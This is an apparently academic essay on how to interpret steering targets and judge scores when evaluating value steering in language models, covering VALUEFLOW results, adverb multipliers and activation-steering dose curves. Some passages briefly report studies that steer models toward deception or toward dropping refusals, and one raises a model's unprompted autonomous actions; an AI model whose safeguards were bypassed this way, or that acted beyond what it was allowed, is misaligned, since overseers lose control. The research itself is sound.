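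**A bending check** finds the relabelling closest to equal steps that makes two means tie. For two models, Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula becomes:

C = d / (r × √((n - 2) × V))

Here d is the difference between the means, r is the highest label minus the lowest, n is the number of possible ratings, and V is the variance of the differences in cumulative shares across the steps. If the solution requires a negative step, researchers need a longer calculation. For K and M, d is 0.15, r is 4, n is 5 and V is 0.0092, so C is 0.23. The labels that produce the tie are about 1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.4 and 5.

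K's lead over M would therefore only just hold under the average bend that Kaiser and Lepinteur found in people. To test whether it holds under a particular AI judge's bend, researchers could use that judge's paired comparisons to estimate the average latent score of the texts it gives each rating from 1 to 5. They could then recalculate both models' means, replacing each rating with its estimated average.

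## What does a steering target such as "+2" mean?

When researchers ask a model to express benevolence at "+2", they score its answer to see whether the steering worked. In VALUEFLOW, targets run from -2 to +2 but scores run from -10 to +10, so an answer steered to +2 isn't expected to score 2. Kim and colleagues call a model steerable if the measured intensity roughly matches the requested one, but they also explain that each target is a relative level within its value's range. Someone therefore has to decide which scores match each target.

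### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Kim and colleagues describe their aim as calibrated control of intensity, which could mean any of the following:

- **Order:** a higher target gives an answer that expresses the value more strongly. An ordinal scale is enough to check this.
- **Reference texts:** the answer is about as strong as the texts that represent its target. This needs only an ordinal scale and some fixed anchor texts, because a judge can compare the answer with them.
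- **Equal steps:** equal differences between targets give equal differences between answers. This requires an interval scale.

If "+2" is also supposed to be twice as far from neutral as "+1", the scale needs a true zero as well.

VALUEFLOW has reference texts for every target. They score from -10 to -7 for a target of -2, from -7 to -3 for -1, from 3 to 7 for +1, and from 7 to 10 for +2. Three invented models show how the meanings differ:

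| Model | Score at -2 | Score at -1 | Score at +1 | Score at +2 | Keeps the order | Matches the reference texts | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Yes | No | No |
| S | -9 | -4 | 4 | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| T | -1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |

Model T has equal steps because its scores for the targets -1 and +1, which are two units apart, differ by twice as much as its other neighbouring scores. Cubing every score would keep the order but turn Model T's scores into -1, 0, 8 and 27, so its steps would no longer be equal. Model S would still match the reference texts, because their scores would be cubed too.

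A model can match the reference texts at every level and still have almost any spacing between levels. For example, a score of 6.9 for +1 and 7.1 for +2 would put both in the right bands, but so would 3.1 for +1 and 10 for +2.

### How ten models responded

Kim and colleagues steered ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemma-3-27B, towards 32 values. They used 500 prompts, 100 from each of five datasets. Newer models may respond differently.

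In one version of the experiment, the instructions described a person who "strongly values", "slightly values", "slightly rejects" or "strongly rejects" something. In the other, the model read three texts from the band for its target and had to infer the values of the person behind them. For benevolence at +2, one text is "Rescuing people from concentration camps", which scores +8.5.

Phi-4 and Claude-4-Sonnet moved least, especially towards negative targets. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4 moved most in both directions, and the other four models were in between. The example texts gave the same grouping but less extreme shifts.

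Steering also affected some values more than others. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism and most of the rights rose with positive targets but fell little with negative ones, while many of Schwartz's values and the duties moved in both directions. Security was already high without steering, so it mostly moved down.

In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues steered four values directly and also through related values. For conformity, for example, they used following rules and interpersonal conformity. These are the average scores of the steered answers:

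| Value | Direct, negative target | Direct, positive target | Through related values, negative | Through related values, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | -3.3 | 6.5 | -3.7 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | 4.7 | 7.1 | -1.7 | 7.5 |
| Face (public image) | 5.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Humility | 2.5 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

The averages are in the right order for all four values, but they often don't match the reference texts. Models told to reject conformity produced answers that averaged +4.7, in the band for "slightly values". VALUEFLOW's zero may be a point or two away from neutral, which is too little to explain a score this high. Steering through the related values brought the average down to -1.7, still not low enough for the "slightly rejects" band. The drop shows that the models could write less conformist answers when the instructions were more specific.

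The evaluator may contribute to the ceiling on positive steering. If an answer ranks above every anchor text it is compared with, the evaluator caps its score at the strongest anchor's score, however much stronger the answer is.

### Refusals and fading targets

The same small gain can have different causes. Kim and colleagues asked models to answer as someone who strongly rejects the wellbeing of people close to them, and to decide whether to give up a luxury to donate to charity. Gemini kept the money, Phi-4 suggested dividing it, and Claude declined to play the role.

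Refusals were most common at -2. Claude-4-Sonnet and Phi-4 were both hard to steer away from benevolence and universalism. Refusals help to explain this for Claude, which refused far more often than other models on these values, but not for Phi-4, which was among the models that refused least.

An average that includes refusals can be far from the score of any single response. For example, a judge may give a refusal to be cruel +5 because it counts the refusal as support for benevolence. If 30 of 100 responses are such refusals and the other 70 score -5, the average is -2.

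A target's effect can also fade. When Gemma-3 and Qwen3 received a benevolence target only at the start of a 100-turn conversation, their answers gradually drifted back towards neutral. The drift was slightly faster after a negative target.

### Is "strongly" twice "slightly"?

The numbers +1 and +2 suggest that "strongly" has twice the effect of "slightly". The psychologist Norman Cliff, who later wrote of measurement theory's "revolution that never happened", studied words like these in the 1950s. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that some words multiply the psychological value of others, and found support in ratings that Mosier had collected. Hersh and Caramazza explain that in Mosier's data, adding a word such as "very" or "extremely" moved an adjective away from the neutral point, towards the extreme. Cliff (1959), in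 *Adverbs as Multipliers*, developed the idea further. It can be written as:

value of the phrase = K + c × s

Here K is the neutral point, c is the adverb's multiplier, and s is the adjective's distance from neutral, which is positive for "good" and negative for "bad".

The order of the phrases alone provides some evidence for this formula. "Very" makes "good" more favourable but "bad" less favourable. An adverb that added a fixed amount would move both words in the same direction, and this would remain true under any relabelling of the scale that kept the order.

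The size of the multipliers is harder to establish. If the same formula applies to "values" and "rejects", the multiplier of "strongly" divided by that of "slightly" is:

(strongly values - strongly rejects) / (slightly values - slightly rejects)

K cancels out of both gaps, so calculating this ratio requires only an interval scale. Suppose answers steered with the four phrases score 8, 5, 3 and 2, from "strongly values" down to "strongly rejects". The ratio is (8 - 2) / (5 - 3) = 3, so "strongly" is three times "slightly". The neutral point is 3.5, because 8 is three times as far above it as 5, and 2 is three times as far below it as 3.

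However, any four scores in this order fit the formula exactly unless the ratio is 1, so researchers can't test the formula for a single value with VALUEFLOW's four phrases. They could add a third verb, such as "tolerates", or check whether the ratio is the same across many values and models.

Even if "strongly" doubles the strength of a phrase, it may not double the strength of a model's answer. Mosier's participants judged the phrases, whereas a steered model turns the phrase into advice, which may be stronger or weaker than the phrase. The multipliers may also differ between languages. Cliff (1960), in *Adverb-Adjective Combination in Overseas Groups*, suggested that this kind of analysis could help explore linguistic similarities and differences.

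### Comparing gains and combining targets

A gain has a natural zero, since an answer that doesn't change has a gain of 0. If the scores for a value form an interval scale, it makes sense to say that its gain at +2 is twice its gain at +1. We can also compare the gains of two models that start from different default scores, such as one that moves from 0 to 3 and one that moves from 6 to 8.

Comparing gains between values also requires a common unit, and VALUEFLOW's scales don't have one because they were fitted separately. A gain of 1 point for conformity and 3 for hedonism therefore doesn't show that hedonism moved further. Researchers could instead report how often steering worked. If the steered answer outranks the default on 55% of prompts for conformity and 90% for hedonism, hedonism is easier to move in the intended direction. This comparison needs only the order of the two answers,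 but it doesn't show how far either value moved.

The same problem affects targets for two values at once. Kim and colleagues steered pairs of values towards targets such as (2,1), meaning +2 for one and +1 for the other. They report that similar values combine "approximately additively" and that the gains follow the intended ratio, but these two claims require different types of scale.

Additivity can be checked separately on each value's scale. Suppose (2,1) means steering benevolence to +2 and universalism to +1. If the effects are additive, the gain in benevolence under (2,1) should equal its gain from steering benevolence alone to +2 plus its gain from steering universalism alone to +1. The gain in universalism should add up in the same way. Each sum stays on one scale, so two interval scales are enough.

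A 2 to 1 effect requires a common unit for the two values. If the answers gain 4 points for benevolence and 2 for universalism, the ratio is 2 to 1. But if we halve the size of a universalism point, the same answers gain 4 points for both values, and the ratio becomes 1 to 1. Even without a common unit, the judge's comparisons could show that (2,1) produces more benevolent and less universalist answers than (1,2), because that claim is only about order.

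When Kim and colleagues set two opposed values, conformity and hedonism, to -2, one fell sharply while the other fell much less or rose slightly. In tests with five values, the value set to +2 largely determined the result, and negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it. Conformity could fall even with a positive target if universalism was set to +2. The effect of "+1" therefore depends on the other targets in the prompt.

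### Training towards a target score

Some methods aim for an exact score instead of describing the target in words. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, trained a small network to predict an answer's final score from a language model's internal state while it is still writing. Their method then repeatedly adjusts that state to reduce:

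(predicted score - target score)²

The squared term penalises predictions that are too high as well as too low. Most steering methods only push an attribute up or down.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the method on two small models, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini. Each answer had a target score from 0 to 4 for each of five attributes, including helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and counted as a success only if all five scores matched. In the main tests, the method succeeded on 6.6% to 30.7% of the answers that had originally missed the target, compared with 2.2% to 9.5% when the researchers put the target scores in the prompt. The method had the highest success rate in all eight combinations of model and target. The test left out answers that were already on target, so it doesn't show how many of them the method would have moved off target.

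An answer that hits its target still counts as a success if the scorer is only ordinal. Squaring the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 keeps their order and turns a target of 3 into 9, and every answer that scored 3 now scores 9. The distance to the target, however, depends on the spacing between scores. Answers scoring 2 and 4 both miss a target of 3 by one point, but after squaring they miss it by 5 and 7, so training on the squared difference would treat the two misses differently. Adding up the distances for all five attributes also assumes that a point of verbosity equals a point of correctness.

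The predicted score is an average over the ways the answer might continue. If half the possible continuations would score 0 and half would score 4, the prediction is 2. The method then makes no adjustment for a target of 2, even though no continuation would score 2. Like any average, the prediction also depends on the spacing of the scores.

The same reward model, a program that scores answers, provided both the training scores and the scores for the final answers. Hitting the target therefore shows that this reward model gives the answer the target score, not that people would.

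### A precise dose with an uncertain response

Activation steering controls the dose more precisely than words can. It adds a vector v to the model's internal activity h:

new activity = h + α × v

The coefficient α is a ratio quantity, because 0 means no intervention and 4 adds exactly twice as much of the vector as 2. This holds only for the same vector at the same point in the same model. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), the highest coefficient was 4,096 for one model and between 13 and 77 for the others.

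The response is a judge's score, and its spacing affects the shape of the curve. The table shows two invented responses with their original scores, square roots and squares:

| Coefficient | Response 1 | Square root | Square | Response 2 | Square root | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 36 | 6 | 2.4 | 36 |
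| 4 | 8 | 2.8 | 64 | 2 | 1.4 | 4 |

Response 1 is linear in its original scores, levels off if we take square roots, and accelerates if we square them. On an ordinal scale, all three descriptions are equally valid. Response 2 rises until the coefficient reaches 2 and then falls, whichever labels we use. A reversal is therefore a finding about order, while "linear" and "saturating" are findings about a particular scale. (With averages over many answers, relabelling can move or remove a peak unless the scores at one coefficient dominate those at the other.)

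In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception and imitating public figures. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. On average, the ratings rose at low steering coefficients, then peaked and fell as the coefficient increased, while the answers steadily became less coherent and relevant. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

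The fall may occur because the text stops making sense. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which a concept is a set of words. As the steering coefficient grows, the total probability of the target words rises along an S-shaped curve, but most individual words become more likely and then less likely. Tests on eleven language models supported these predictions. A model that repeats a few target words might therefore assign the concept a high probability while a judge sees little sign of the trait. The S-shape also depends on the response scale, since a logistic curve becomes a straight line when probabilities are converted to log odds.

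In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a model that could use tools or ask the user for help, and found that the effect of increasing the coefficient varied between vectors. With a coefficient of 2 on the autonomy vector, the average number of actions the model took without asking rose from 0.30 to 2.10 per task. This sevenfold increase in actions does not mean that autonomy increased sevenfold. Above 5, the model stopped using tools altogether. A coefficient of 2 on the vector for eagerness to use tools had the opposite of the intended effect, raising the share of tasks with no tool calls from 38% to 58%, but a coefficient of 3 roughly tripled the average number of calls. Two other vectors only suppressed activity.

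The effect of steering can also depend on the setting. Pinto steered models to refuse requests, or to stop refusing them, both in ordinary chat and when they worked as agents. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect on the agent varied with the steering coefficient, from 0.07 to 1.11 times the effect in chat. A researcher who tested only one coefficient could conclude either that steering transfers poorly to agents or that it becomes stronger there.

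Pinto instead compared the coefficients at which the two response curves reached their midpoints. The direction of the difference was the same with five curve shapes, but its size varied by a factor of up to 2.99. In one case that Pinto excluded, the agent's response was close to its maximum at a coefficient of 30 and had vanished by 43, after the output had become incoherent.

Steering vectors for values have so far had limited effects. Kim and colleagues tried coefficients from -10 to +10 on Qwen3-32B, and even the largest shifts were modest. Combining vectors makes control harder. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested vectors for 36 writing traits and combined up to four at a time. With every method they compared, adding more vectors weakened the expression of the traits.

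### A target that needs only order and anchor texts

A researcher can specify a steering target without assuming equal steps. Suppose a judge consistently ranks the four answers about the bonus D, C, B and A, from least to most fair. The first three can serve as anchor texts that divide all other answers into levels:

| Target | Where the judge must place the answer |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | No higher than D |
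| Level 2 | Above D, but no higher than C |
| Level 3 | Above C, but no higher than B |
| Level 4 | Above B |

Answer A is an example of level 4. The levels run from 1 to 4 because labels from -2 to +2 would imply a neutral point in the middle. The full specification would be:

- **Fix the anchors before steering.** They should answer the same question as the model, and people should agree with the judge about their order. With 500 prompts, this takes 1,500 anchor texts per value. A shared set would be cheaper, but the judge would have to compare advice about a bonus with texts on unrelated subjects.
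- **Place each answer by paired comparison.** The judge compares it with each anchor several times in both orders of presentation, and the majority decides. If the verdicts contradict each other, for example by placing an answer above B but below C, the answer counts as unplaced.
- **Report the outcomes separately.** For each target, researchers would give the shares of answers that hit the level, fell below it, went above it, refused, became incoherent or couldn't be placed. They shouldn't average the level numbers.
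- **Compare targets on the same prompt.** Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering can work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Researchers should therefore report how often the level 4 answer outranks the level 3 answer to the same prompt.
- **Give every value its own anchors.** A combined target could be level 4 for fairness and level 3 for benevolence. An answer would succeed if it hit both, without any assumption about how a step in fairness compares with a step in benevolence.

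With activation steering, researchers would also report the range of coefficients at which most answers hit the target. Relabelling the scores can't change that range, because it depends only on comparisons with the anchors. Researchers should search for the range in small steps, since a coefficient can be too high as well as too low to hit the target.
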